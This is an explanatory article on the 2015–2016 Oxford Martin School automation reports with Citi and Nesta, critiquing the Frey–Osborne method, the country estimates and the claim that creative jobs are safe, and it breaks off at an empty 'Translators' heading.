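# The Oxford Martin School's automation reports with Citi and Nesta, 2015–2016

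## What were the reports, and what method did they inherit?

Between February 2015 and January 2016 the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, published three reports on the work that computers and robots could take over. They wrote two of them with the bank Citi and one with Hasan Bakhshi of Nesta, a British innovation charity. All three build on Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), a working paper in which they classed 47 per cent of American jobs as being at high risk of automation.

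According to the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), that paper also led to the research group behind the Citi reports. The School, a part of the university that works on global problems, set up the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment in January 2015 with Citi's support, and Frey and Osborne became its directors. The programme is now called the Programme on the Future of Work. According to its page on the School's website, Citi still supports it, and the joint series has reached *Technology at Work v7.0*.

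*Technology at Work* (Frey and Osborne, February 2015) covered the effect of digital technology on jobs, wages and growth. *Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, April 2015) used the same statistical technique to identify creative occupations and examine whether their creativity protects them from automation. *Technology at Work v2.0* (Frey, Osborne and colleagues, January 2016) returned to questions from the first report, including how the risk of automation differs between countries and between cities.

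Both Citi reports belong to Citi GPS, a series the bank writes for its clients. According to the covers, the series is meant to help clients "profit in a fast-changing and interconnected world", and the publication is not a research report. Citi's analysts contributed whole passages, such as those on the market for industrial robots and on share prices. The occupational estimates, however, come from an academic working paper. Its journal version, Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment* (2016), appeared in September 2016, after all three reports.

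### The 2013 method

Until then, economists had mostly sorted work by whether it was routine. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in tasks that a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had extended automation beyond these tasks, because an algorithm with enough recorded examples can perform a task whose rules nobody can state. Driving was their favourite example. In 2004 Levy and Murnane had found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic, but in October 2010 Google announced that it had several self-driving cars.

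So Frey and Osborne started from the other end. They supposed that engineers could already automate almost any task, given sufficient data, and asked what still stood in the way. From the technical literature and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department they drew three "bottlenecks":

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled to recognise and handle irregular objects in cluttered places. A private home is hard for a robot, and a warehouse much easier, particularly once somebody has stuck bar codes on the floor to guide it.
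- **Creative intelligence.** Producing something new is easy for a program. The difficulty lies in stating what makes a new thing valuable, since people disagree about that and change their minds.
- **Social intelligence.** Negotiating, persuading and caring depend on reading emotion in real time, and on a stock of common sense that people can rarely put into words.

Frey and Osborne then had to turn these ideas into a number for each occupation. They took their job descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of the skills and tasks each occupation involves. After merging some entries and dropping those without data, they had 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs, or about 97 per cent of American employment in 2010.

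With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then hand-labelled 70 of the 702 occupations, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. For each one, they asked whether, given enough data, one could specify its tasks well enough for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. An occupation got a 1 if they considered all its tasks automatable and a 0 otherwise.

For the other 632, they used nine O\*NET measures that they chose to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and the frequency of work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of these scores reflect the level of skill that a job demands. For manual dexterity, screwing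 in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium one, and open-heart surgery a high one.

A statistical model, the classifier, links the nine scores to the labels. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f* for how automatable it is, and converts that score into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A hidden score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and one of about 0.85 to a probability of 0.7. The simplest way to get *f* would be a weighted sum of the nine measures. Frey and Osborne instead chose a Gaussian process, which does not fix such a formula in advance. It starts with a range of smooth curves and gives more weight to those that agree with the hand labels, so occupations with similar skill profiles get similar probabilities. An occupation unlike any of the labelled ones gets a probability closer to 0.5, which reflects the model's uncertainty.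 A Gaussian process can also account for combinations of skills, such as when one matters only if another is high.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. The Gaussian process scored 0.894 on a standard measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The weighted sum scored 0.827. This good result shows that the group labelled occupations in a way that tracks the nine measures, but it cannot show that the labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged this by treating each label as a noisy version of a truth that nobody can know until a job has actually been automated. The model can smooth out a stray mistake, but if the labellers overestimated how easily a whole family of jobs could be automated, its predictions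 for every similar occupation would be too high as well.

The last step was to sort the occupations into three groups, with cut-offs at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and to add up the people working in each. The high-risk group held 47 per cent of American employment, the medium group 19 per cent and the low group 33 per cent. The 47 per cent therefore includes every job in occupations above 0.7, some 65 million in all, and excludes every job in an occupation at 0.69.

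Most workers in transport, logistics, office support and factory production fell into the high-risk group. So did many service and sales workers, such as cashiers and telemarketers, who deal with the public but don't need much social intelligence. Managers, teachers, most health professionals, engineers and artists were rated low risk. Paralegals were rated high risk, while the lawyers they assist were rated low risk. The probability of automation fell as pay and education rose, which led Frey and Osborne to expect that computers, after decades of replacing people in middle-income work, would now mainly displace the low-paid.

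The creative and social measures account for most of this pattern. Originality averaged 51 out of 100 in low-risk occupations and 32 in high-risk ones, while manual dexterity was higher in the high-risk occupations, at 36 compared with 22. Frey and Osborne explained the medium-risk group by its physical demands, but the averages only partly support this. Cramped work was most common in that group, but finger and manual dexterity were both slightly higher in high-risk jobs.

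### What "at risk" means

Frey and Osborne called an occupation "at risk" if it could become technically possible to automate it over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Their figures leave out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and any new work that technology might create. They also leave out the common case in which a machine takes over part of a job and the worker spends the time on something else. A later line of criticism started from this omission.

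In the second Citi report, Frey and colleagues gave the example of cashiers. Self-service tills had already displaced many of them, so the work could be automated, but the United States still had more than 3 million cashiers.

Readers had some reason to mistake the 47 per cent for a forecast, although the labelling question concerned the equipment of the day and contained no date. Frey and Osborne added the timescale of a decade or two when they interpreted the results. They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the occupations at the top "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". When the Oxford Martin School (2015) announced the new programme, it presented the 47 per cent as a prediction of the jobs that automation could eliminate over two decades.

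### Carrying the figures to Britain

O\*NET covers American occupations only. A researcher applying the Frey–Osborne method elsewhere needs a crosswalk, a table that matches one country's occupational categories to another's. Angus Knowles-Cutler, a partner at the professional services firm Deloitte, worked with Frey and Osborne on a British version, which Deloitte published as *Agiletown* (2014). *Agiletown* put 35 per cent of UK jobs at high risk and 40 per cent at low risk. The shares for London were 30 and 51 per cent.

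Bakhshi and colleagues followed the same procedure five months later and described it. Official tables match American occupations to an international classification, and match that classification to British occupations. When several American occupations correspond to one British occupation, the British one receives the average of their probabilities, weighted by occupation size. The procedure assumes that a job requires similar skills in both countries.

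They also warned against comparing the British 35 per cent directly with the American 47 per cent. The US study used 702 occupations and the UK study used 369 broader ones, and with fixed cut-offs the breadth of a category affects how many workers count as high risk. If a British category covers two American occupations of equal size, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and nobody in it counts as high risk, although half of the same workers would in the American figures. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.5, the average is 0.725 and everyone in the category counts as high risk. Some of the gap between the countries may well reflect a different mix of jobs, but we can't work out how much from the two totals alone.

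Knowles-Cutler (2015), in *Computers, robots and tripod martians*, gave historical figures that are relevant to what "risk" means. London had lost 44 per cent of its secretarial and executive assistant posts and 58 per cent of its filing clerk posts since 2001, but total employment in the city rose from 3.6 million in 2006 to just under 4.3 million in 2014.

### The argument of the first Citi report

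Past waves of technology had destroyed occupations without leaving people permanently out of work. In *Technology at Work*, Frey and Osborne explained that machines displace workers but also make goods cheaper, which leaves people more to spend on other things and so creates work elsewhere. In his summary for the second report, Citi's Robert Garlick gave three reasons to expect a worse outcome this time: technology was changing faster, it affected more kinds of work, and fewer people shared in the gains.

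As evidence on speed, Frey and Osborne cited research on how long inventions take to spread. The spindle took 119 years on average to spread outside Europe, while the internet took seven years to spread across the globe. A Citi chart similarly compared the 75 years the telephone took to reach 50 million users with the 35 days the game Angry Birds took. That comparison is weak because the game spread over phones and networks that people already had. The evidence on scope came from the 2013 paper, updated with examples from law, medicine and banking.

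Frey and Osborne relied most on the third reason. Each pound of growth in British GDP came with about 90 pence of growth in median wages between 1980 and 2000, but only 43 pence from 2000 to 2007. The three largest companies in Detroit had 1.2 million workers and a market value of $36 billion in 1990, whereas the three leading firms in Silicon Valley had 137,000 workers and a market value of $1.09 trillion in 2014. It is less clear how much technology contributed to these changes. Frey and Osborne used an estimate that cheaper capital goods explained about half of the fall in labour's share of income. They also conceded that the top 1 per cent's share of income had grown much less in Japan, Germany and France, which had access to the same technology.

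If innovation was speeding up, growth should have risen, but American output per head had grown by only 0.9 per cent a year since 2000, against 2.7 per cent between 1939 and 2000. Economists such as Robert Gordon concluded that innovation had slowed. Frey and Osborne cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's argument that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology before productivity rises. They added that a slowdown would not explain why pay had fallen behind productivity.

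On new work, the report drew on a study by Frey and the economist Thor Berger, which searched official classifications for industries that first appeared in the 2000s, such as online auctions and video streaming. In 2010 these industries employed only about 0.5 per cent of the American workforce, at an average wage more than twice the national median. The count is narrow, as Frey and Osborne partly admitted when they called it an indication. It misses new occupations in old industries, such as web designers at banks. Frey and Osborne themselves quoted an estimate of more than 750,000 Americans working in the "app economy", which alone is about half a per cent of employment.

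The report's main new figures were the shares of American jobs at high risk of automation in each industry: 87 per cent in accommodation and food services, 62 per cent in manufacturing, 54 per cent in finance and insurance, and 10 per cent in information. These shares are based on 98 million workers instead of 138 million, because O\*NET records an industry for an occupation only when at least a tenth of that occupation's workers are in that industry.

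About countries Frey and Osborne were more careful. The same occupations would be at risk everywhere, they wrote, but the 47 per cent did not transfer. They collected other researchers' attempts to apply their probabilities in Europe, among them one by the think tank Bruegel, which had used just 22 broad job categories and arrived at 54 per cent for the European Union. More detailed studies of single countries mostly gave lower figures:

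| Country | High risk, 22 categories (Bruegel) | High risk, finer classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 51% | 36% (410 occupations) |
| Sweden | 47% | 53% (109 occupations); 37% (353 occupations) |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 35% (369 occupations) |

Frey and Osborne thought the broad categories probably overstated the risk, because a small high-risk occupation can raise the figure for a large category of mostly safer work. For Sweden, the choice of classification changed the estimate by 16 percentage points, more than the 15-point gap between Sweden, the lowest country in Bruegel's ranking, and Romania, the highest.

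The first report accepted Bruegel's finding that the share of jobs at risk falls as national income rises. It expected developing countries to have more automatable jobs, since low wages there give employers little reason to replace people with machines. But it had no estimates for countries outside Europe and the United States. The second report added these a year later, using figures from the World Bank.

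## Why did poorer countries come out as most at risk?

In the second Citi report, Frey and colleagues added figures for poorer countries, which the first report had lacked. They put 85 per cent of jobs in Ethiopia at risk of automation, 77 per cent in China, 72 per cent in Thailand and 69 per cent in India, against an average of 57 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share tended to fall as income per head rose, but the pattern was loose. Uzbekistan came out lowest, at 55 per cent, and Nigeria had the same 65 per cent as the much richer Argentina.

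The estimates came from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, whose topic that year was digital technology. Its researchers applied the probabilities that Frey and Osborne had calculated for American occupations to the mix of occupations in each of about 40 countries, drawn from household surveys and labour statistics. They concluded that two-thirds of all jobs in the developing world were susceptible to automation "from a pure technological standpoint".

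### Farm work and the ranking

Each occupation had the same probability of automation in every country, so a country could score higher only by having a larger share of its workers in high-probability occupations. In poor countries these were mostly farming jobs, since Frey and Osborne had given crop labourers a probability of 0.87. The development researchers Schlogl and Sumner found that the country estimates rose with the share of workers in agriculture and fell with the share in services.

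Rich countries once had these jobs too. The United States had 12 million farm workers in 1910 and 700,000 a century later, in a population more than three times as large. The World Bank explained that developing countries had higher shares because many of the automatable jobs in advanced economies had already gone. Schlogl and Sumner add that many jobs in developing countries have probably been automatable for a long time. Farm work, for example, can be mechanised with tractors, without machine learning.

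Frey and Osborne designed their method to identify jobs that machine learning had newly made it possible to automate. Ethiopia's place in the ranking, however, largely reflects work that older machines could already do but that, for economic reasons, has not yet been mechanised there.

### The adjusted estimates

The World Bank therefore plotted two estimates for each country. The unadjusted one reflects technical feasibility alone. For the adjusted one, the Bank's researchers lowered the probabilities for countries that earlier technologies had been slow to reach, using work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on those delays.

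The Washington think tank Brookings reprinted both the unadjusted and adjusted figures for a selection of countries. Its *Jobs and Automation* (2017) says that slow adoption and low wages make most of the jobs in developing countries safer in the short term than the unadjusted figures imply. Its *May Day and the future of labor in Africa* gives Ethiopia's adjusted share as 45 per cent, little more than half the unadjusted one. That number is probably an approximate reading from the chart, because the same article puts Thailand above 75 per cent, while Citi's figure is 72. The adjustment changed the OECD figures much less, and some African countries ended up below them.

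Frey and colleagues reproduced only the unadjusted estimates, though they included the qualification in their text. They wrote that automating many jobs in the developing world was not yet worthwhile because labour was so cheap, and they expected the disruption to arrive there later than in rich countries. They cited cotton spinning as a precedent, since it mechanised first in eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high relative to the price of capital. But the infographic at the front of the report shows 85 per cent for Ethiopia with no such warning, and the passage on cheap labour comes some fifteen pages later.

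The adjustment is rough. Delays have been shrinking. Steamships and motor ships took 131 years to reach Indonesia after their first use in Britain, while the computer took 11 years to get from the United States to Vietnam. A correction based on older technologies may therefore exaggerate the wait. But Comin and Mestieri also found that new technologies, once they arrive, now spread less widely through poor countries relative to rich ones, and that this accounts for 82 per cent of the growth in the income gap since 1820. A correction for arrival times alone leaves this out. It also reflects wages only indirectly, as one of the things that slowed earlier technologies down. The adjusted figures are more useful as evidence that economics matters a great deal than as an estimate of how many jobs are safe.

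### Average probability or share of workers?

Frey and colleagues labelled the country figures on their chart as the share of employment at "high risk", which would mean a probability above the 0.7 cut-off. The World Bank's note on its method describes a different calculation, an average of the probabilities "weighted by employment". The label on the World Bank's chart, the share of employment that can be computerised, could fit either calculation.

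The adjusted estimates also suggest that each country's figure is an average probability across workers. If the researchers applied the same discount to every occupation in a country, lowering Ethiopia's average from 85 to 45 per cent would mean multiplying each probability by about 0.53. Even an occupation at 0.99 would then fall to 0.52, so the share of workers above 0.7 would be zero, not 45 per cent.

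An invented country shows how far the two calculations can differ. Say that 60 per cent of its workers are farm labourers with a probability of 0.87, 20 per cent are sellers at 0.92 and 20 per cent are teachers at 0.01. By the cut-off, all the labourers and sellers count and none of the teachers do, which makes 80 per cent. The average is

0.6 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.71

or 71 per cent. Here the cut-off gives the higher figure, because it rounds 0.87 and 0.92 up to 1.

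For the United States, the difference is in the opposite direction. Frey and Osborne put 47, 19 and 33 per cent of workers in their high, medium and low groups. If every worker had the probability at the midpoint of their group (0.85, 0.5 and 0.15), the American average would be about 54 per cent. This rough figure fits the World Bank's text, which gives a range of 50 to 60 per cent for the United States and Europe and cites Frey and Osborne's paper. It also removes an oddity in the Citi report, where the United States, at 47 per cent, seems ten points safer than the OECD average.

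The infographic in the Citi report mixes the two measures. It shows cut-off figures for the United States (47 per cent) and the United Kingdom (35 per cent) next to averages for other countries, and gives the World Bank as the source for all of them. The 38-point gap between Ethiopia, at 85 per cent, and the United States therefore compares an average with a cut-off figure. Poorer countries would still come out higher if the infographic used one measure throughout, but the size of the gap would depend on the measure. The gap between the invented country and the United States is 33 points by the cut-off and about 17 by the average.

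### Does the same job involve the same tasks?

The World Bank's estimates, like the British ones, assume that a job involves much the same work as it does in the United States. This is a reasonable approximation for Britain but doubtful for Ethiopia, starting with its largest group of workers.

The World Bank scored subsistence farmers, but the American classification has no such category, so a crosswalk has to give them the score of some American occupation. Frey and Osborne gave crop labourers 0.87, but gave farmers and ranchers, who manage the land and decide what to grow, only about 0.05. An Ethiopian smallholder does both jobs. If half of the farm workers in the invented country counted as farmers instead of labourers, its average would drop from 71 to 46 per cent. Since most Ethiopians work on the land, Ethiopia could average 85 per cent only if smallholders received a score close to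 the labourers'.

Office and shop work raises a similar problem. In the World Bank's surveys of urban workers in developing countries, only about a third used a computer at work. Software can take over an American bookkeeper's tasks partly because the records are already digital. Where records are on paper, somebody has to digitise them first. The researchers also thought jobs in developing countries more often depended on manual dexterity, which they expected to slow automation. The unadjusted estimates leave all of this out, and the direction of the error is not always clear, since a job that uses less technology may also be simpler and so easier to automate.

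### Whole occupations or separate tasks?

A second assumption affects rich countries as much as poor ones. The Frey–Osborne method gives every worker in an occupation the same probability, although two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. In 2016 the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn tried to correct for this by estimating how automatable each worker's job was, using an international survey of adult skills that records the tasks individual workers perform. They estimated that only 9 per cent of jobs across 21 OECD countries were at high risk.

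Schlogl and Sumner point out that the link with national income also disappeared. Russia, the poorest country in the sample, had the least automatable work, and Germany and Austria had the most. This weakens the idea that poverty as such makes a workforce easier to replace. But it can't refute the Citi report's ranking, because the 21 economies had fairly similar structures and none had as large a share of farm workers as Ethiopia.

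Part of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent again comes from the cut-off. Schlogl and Sumner also found that the consultancy McKinsey's estimates of average automatability were about 10 points higher than the average in Arntz and colleagues' OECD study. McKinsey's figures lie between 41 and 56 per cent, so the OECD study's average was probably in the thirties or low forties. Many workers had moderately automatable jobs, and few were above the cut-off. Frey and Osborne's model put far more people near the extremes.

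In defence of the occupational approach, Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if a machine could do all of its tasks, so they had not simply overlooked the harder ones. Employers can also reorganise work. A cashier's work helping confused customers is hard to automate, but a shop can give that task to one attendant who watches six self-service tills, and the other cashiers may still lose their jobs. In banking, however, the World Bank reports that branches and employment grew as cash machines spread, and staff spent more time on customers. Whether the remaining tasks save a job depends on how firms divide them up and how much demand grows, and neither study measured these.

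McKinsey's estimates help to show what happens to the country ranking under another method. The nine countries below appear in both sets:

| Country | Unadjusted estimate used by Citi | McKinsey estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 85% | 50% |
| China | 77% | 51% |
| Thailand | 72% | 55% |
| India | 69% | 52% |
| Costa Rica | 68% | 52% |
| Malaysia | 68% | 51% |
| South Africa | 67% | 41% |
| Argentina | 65% | 48% |
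| Nigeria | 65% | 46% |

Ethiopia falls from first to sixth. Across the nine countries, Schlogl and Sumner found that the two sets shared only about 12 per cent of their variation. In McKinsey's full list of 52 countries, estimates still fell as income rose, but only slightly, from a median of 51 per cent in low-income and lower-middle-income countries to 47 per cent in high-income ones. The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that poorer countries have more automatable work, but very little to the claim that the gap is 20 or 30 points.

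### Premature deindustrialisation

Frey and colleagues also had a reason to worry about developing countries that did not depend on the ranking. Countries such as South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by moving workers from farms into factories. Manufacturing suits this purpose because factories can sell on world markets and copy methods from abroad, and productivity in poorer countries' factories has tended to catch up with that in richer ones. Farming methods are harder to copy because soils and weather vary from place to place. If factories now need fewer workers, poorer countries will find it harder to grow rich in the same way.

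The economist Dani Rodrik calls this premature deindustrialisation, meaning that manufacturing's share of jobs peaks at a lower level, and at a lower national income, than it did in the countries that industrialised first. The share peaked at 45 per cent in the United Kingdom, just before the First World War, but at no more than 15 per cent in Brazil and India. Africa has barely begun to industrialise. Manufacturing provided just over 6 per cent of jobs there in 2008, about the same as three decades earlier, while Asia's share rose from 11 to 16 per cent.

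The peaks are good evidence that industry now employs fewer people as countries grow richer, but weaker evidence that automation is the cause. Brazil reached its peak in 1986, long before the advances in machine learning that the Citi reports describe. Frey and colleagues acknowledged that in some countries factory output had fallen as well as employment, which automation can't explain. Rodrik's other explanation is trade. A country that is relatively poor at manufacturing loses its factories when it opens to imports from one that is better at it.

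Robots could still make matters worse by letting firms in rich countries produce close to their customers again. In a survey of Citi's institutional clients, 70 per cent expected automation and 3D printing to have this effect, with North America gaining most and China losing most. Those were investors' beliefs in 2015, and the costs of robots are firmer evidence. Citi's analysts estimated that an industrial robot in China already paid for itself in under two years, and projected that by 2017 this would take 1.2 years in China and 2.6 in Thailand. Cheap labour was therefore giving factory jobs in middle-income countries less protection from automation, even if it still protected farm jobs in Ethiopia.

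Frey and colleagues looked for a remedy in American cities, where those with many skilled workers had coped best with earlier technology. Frey, Osborne and Thor Berger had estimated the share of jobs at risk in each city. Fresno, in California's farming belt, was highest at 53.8 per cent, and Boston and Washington were lowest at 38.4 per cent. Because these figures cover only the United States, they avoid the problem of applying American risk scores to foreign jobs. The lesson for poor countries is less certain, because Boston drew its graduates from a rich national economy and the Ethiopian government can't do the same.

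### Automation risk and exposure

Since generative AI arrived, researchers have more often estimated exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. High exposure can mean that AI will replace the worker or make the worker more productive. Frey and Osborne estimated only the probability that machines could do the whole job. A software developer has high exposure but a low Frey–Osborne probability, and a farm labourer has the reverse.

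The World Bank anticipated part of this distinction in 2016. Using surveys from ten developing countries, its researchers plotted each occupation's probability of automation against how intensively its workers used digital technology. How much a job involved computers did not show whether it would survive. Secretaries and clerks who work with numbers used a lot of technology, as did managers, but only the managers were hard to replace. Assemblers and hairdressers both used little, but machines could do an assembler's work and not a hairdresser's.

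A different measure may reverse the order of countries. AI that works with text and data mainly affects office work, and rich countries have more of it, so a ranking by exposure should put many of them above Ethiopia. The World Bank itself expected advanced economies to see larger disruptions in the near future, even though a smaller share of their jobs could be automated, because they used more technology at work and paid wages high enough to make automation worthwhile.

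Low wages protect office jobs in poorer countries less well, because software can replace workers without an expensive machine for each one. Pakistan's central bank made 3,000 of its 12,000 employees redundant when it automated its systems. The Indonesian treasury reassigned about 5,000 of its 8,000 staff or gave them new duties when it introduced electronic budgeting.

Call centres are the most important case, since digital technology had brought these jobs to poorer countries. The World Bank singled them out as a concern. In the second Citi report's chapter on countries, Frey and colleagues cited a supplier of automated call handling whose systems cost 60 to 80 per cent less than a traditional call centre. In the next chapter, Citi's Johanna Chua expected India and the Philippines to keep gaining from services that rich countries send abroad. Both views could be right for a time, while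 firms are still moving calls to cheaper countries and have only begun to automate them. But software competes more directly with call-centre workers in Manila than with Ethiopian smallholders, and this difference can't be seen in a national average dominated by farming.

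## Are creative jobs safer from automation, as the Nesta report found?

In the Nesta report, *Creativity vs. Robots*, Bakhshi and colleagues concluded that creative jobs were much harder to automate than others, and that Britain and the United States, which have many of them, might therefore cope better than other economies. Nesta had a practical interest in the subject, as *The Creative Economy and the Future of Employment* (Bakhshi and Windsor, 2015) had called in the same month for a million new creative jobs in the UK by 2030.

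### How the model identified creative jobs

Bakhshi and colleagues used the Oxford Dictionaries definition of creativity, "the use of imagination or original ideas to create something". Britain's culture department, the DCMS, already had an official list of 30 creative occupations. The researchers wanted a probability that each occupation was creative instead of a yes or no, so they used the Frey–Osborne method.

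The team used a crosswalk to match the 30 British occupations to 59 American ones, which became the examples of creative work. They added 61 American occupations that looked clearly non-creative from their O\*NET task descriptions, such as judicial law clerks. From these 120 examples, the model estimated how likely each of the 702 American occupations was to be creative. The team then used the crosswalk to convert the results to British occupations.

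The team compared three classifiers: a weighted sum of the O\*NET scores and two kinds of Gaussian process. The team trained each one on 108 of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other 12, and repeated this for ten random splits. The better Gaussian process had an average AUC of 0.958, which means that given one creative and one non-creative occupation, it would score the creative one higher about 96 times in 100. This added little over the simpler weighted sum, which had an AUC of 0.945 and did better on a second measure, of how well the probabilities fit the labels.

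As with the 2013 model, a high score shows that the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong. The test was also fairly easy because the team had chosen clear cases as its non-creative examples. Bakhshi and colleagues described their method as an independent validation of the official list, but all the creative labels came from that list.

The crosswalk can match occupations poorly. Smiths and forge workers are on the DCMS list of creative occupations, but the crosswalk matches them to Americans who set up and run forging machines. Those machine operators were therefore labelled creative in the training data, despite an originality score of 27 out of 100 and a fine arts score of 0. The model still gave them only a 23 per cent probability of being creative, and the crosswalk applied that figure to British smiths. Bakhshi and colleagues counted this as a refinement of the official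 list. But the figure is based on machine operators, so it is weak evidence about a blacksmith who designs gates. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledged in a note that British craft categories mix creative makers with industrial workers, and that the data can't separate the two.

### The results

With the cut-off at 0.7, 21 per cent of American jobs and 24 per cent of British jobs counted as highly creative, as did 31 per cent of jobs in London. The British jobs span 47 occupations, including 23 of the 30 officially classed as creative. The other 24 include scientists, engineers and schoolteachers.

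Bakhshi and colleagues then compared these results with the existing probabilities of automation. Of the workers in highly creative occupations, 86 per cent in the United States and 87 per cent in the UK were at low or no risk, and the rest were at medium risk. Most jobs with a low probability of being creative were at high risk.

The 30 occupations officially classed as creative were less uniformly safe. In an earlier post for Nesta, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne gave them an average probability of automation of 0.29, just inside the low-risk group.

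Jobs that were safer from automation did not necessarily pay well. Average pay rose with a job's probability of being creative, but fell among the most creative jobs. British musicians earned an average of £16,796 a year and actors £5,091, while IT specialist managers earned £49,128. Education levels followed a similar curve, which led Bakhshi and colleagues to suggest that pay depends more on education than on creativity.

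### Was the link built in?

Bakhshi and colleagues thought their result supported the 2013 hypothesis that creativity is a bottleneck to automation, but that hypothesis had already shaped the automation figures. Two of the nine measures in the 2013 model were originality and knowledge of the fine arts, which Frey and Osborne chose because they believed creative work was hard to automate. They had also labelled some creative occupations, such as fashion designers, as impossible to automate.

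The creativity model, like the automation model, used originality and fine arts scores. An occupation that demands a lot of originality will therefore tend to get a high probability of being creative from one model and a low probability of automation from the other, regardless of what machines can do. Bakhshi and colleagues wrote that London's large creative workforce and low automation risk further supported their argument, but both figures come from the same two models, so the same overlap affects them.

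The link was not completely inevitable, because the automation model had seven other inputs, and a creative job that needed little dexterity or social skill could have come out as high risk. Actors, for example, had a probability of 0.37 and film editors 0.31. The finding that no highly creative job exceeded 0.7 is therefore informative, but only about how strongly the 2013 model weighted creativity.

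To test the finding independently of these scores, researchers could measure what machines can do without using originality as an input, or they could track creative workers' jobs and pay. Both have become possible at scale since 2015.

### The argument from unspecified goals

Besides presenting figures, Bakhshi and colleagues argued that machines do best when people can define success in advance and measure it. A designer or composer often discovers what the finished work should be only while making it. Robots also struggle in cluttered places such as film sets and artists' studios, and a film needs many specialists to coordinate and perform well at the same moment. If anything, they thought they had understated how safe creative jobs are, because computers also make new kinds of creative work possible.

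This argument depends on the assumption that somebody has to define a good result before a machine can produce one. But an algorithm can learn from recorded examples instead, as Frey and Osborne had pointed out about driving. Generative AI learns to write and draw in much the same way, from huge collections of human work. People's ratings of its output then steer it towards what they like.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), Frey and Osborne reconsidered all three bottlenecks. They had written in 2013 that a computer would need a vast store of knowledge, and some way of testing its attempts, to make a subtle joke. In 2024 they wrote that it had both. They accepted that AI could automate many online social tasks, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They thought face-to-face relationships, physical work in unpredictable places and real originality remained hard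 to automate. They argued that AI could write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*, and asked what prompt Marcel Duchamp could have given to produce *Fountain*, the urinal he exhibited as art.

Even if they were right about *Fountain*, the argument applies to few jobs. Most illustrators and copywriters don't invent art forms but work to order in existing styles, and Frey and Osborne now thought machines could manage that kind of creativity.

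Frey and Osborne also changed their account of what would happen to creative workers. They now expected AI to let more people do creative work adequately, as satellite navigation had done for driving, rather than replace the workers. When Uber arrived in an American city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent, according to earlier research by Frey and two co-authors. In experiments on writing and programming, the least skilled gained most from AI. Frey and Osborne therefore expected novices to move into creative work and push down the pay of those already in it. They doubted that demand would grow enough to prevent this, because people have only so many hours to watch and read.

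### What the figures predicted

The Nesta report's appendix gives a "probability of computerisation" for each British industry. The figure is 5.8 per cent for translation and interpretation, 3.5 for artistic creation, 10.6 for photography and 7.7 for computer programming. The label is misleading because it makes these figures look like confident predictions about translators, artists, photographers and programmers.

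The "probability" column in the Nesta report's appendix must show the share of each industry's workers who were in high-risk occupations. The main text puts the share of jobs at high risk at 75 per cent in film projection and 69 per cent in directory publishing, and the column gives the same two figures to one decimal place. The column also gives exactly 0 or 100 per cent for some industries. These could not be average probabilities, because no occupation had a probability of 0 or 1. About one in 17 people in the translation industry had a high-risk job, perhaps in the office. The translators themselves could have had any probability up to 0.7 without affecting that figure.

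The 2013 paper's figures for American occupations are a better test. Interpreters and translators had a 0.38 probability of automation and computer programmers 0.48, so both were at medium risk. Writers, fine artists (a category that includes illustrators) and developers of software applications were all at about 0.04, and photographers were at 0.02, so the predictions of safety for these occupations were confident.

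Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared the 2013 probabilities with a measure based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024. This "AI applicability" score is a form of exposure. It is higher when people use Copilot successfully for a large part of an occupation's work, and it doesn't assume that originality protects anyone. Broady and colleagues took the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest, and matched 70 of them to the 2013 probabilities and to American employment data. These seven all come from the high-scoring group:

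| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | AI applicability (2024) | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |
| Journalists | 0.07 | 0.39 | −6% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 | +9% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | −1% |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | 0.36 | +15% |

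The Copilot scores contradict the idea that AI can't do creative work. Translators had the highest score of all 70 occupations, and writers scored nearly as high. The employment figures fit the 2013 model better. Proofreading jobs fell by a third, as the model would suggest, while employment of writers and editors held steady, but the model was clearly wrong about technical writers.

The pay figures look slightly worse for creative work. Average pay rose by 14 per cent for translators and 16 per cent for writers, compared with averages of 21 to 26 per cent in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. The data end only two years after ChatGPT's release, cover the disruption of the pandemic, and leave out the self-employed, who do much of the writing, translation and illustration.

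### Translators

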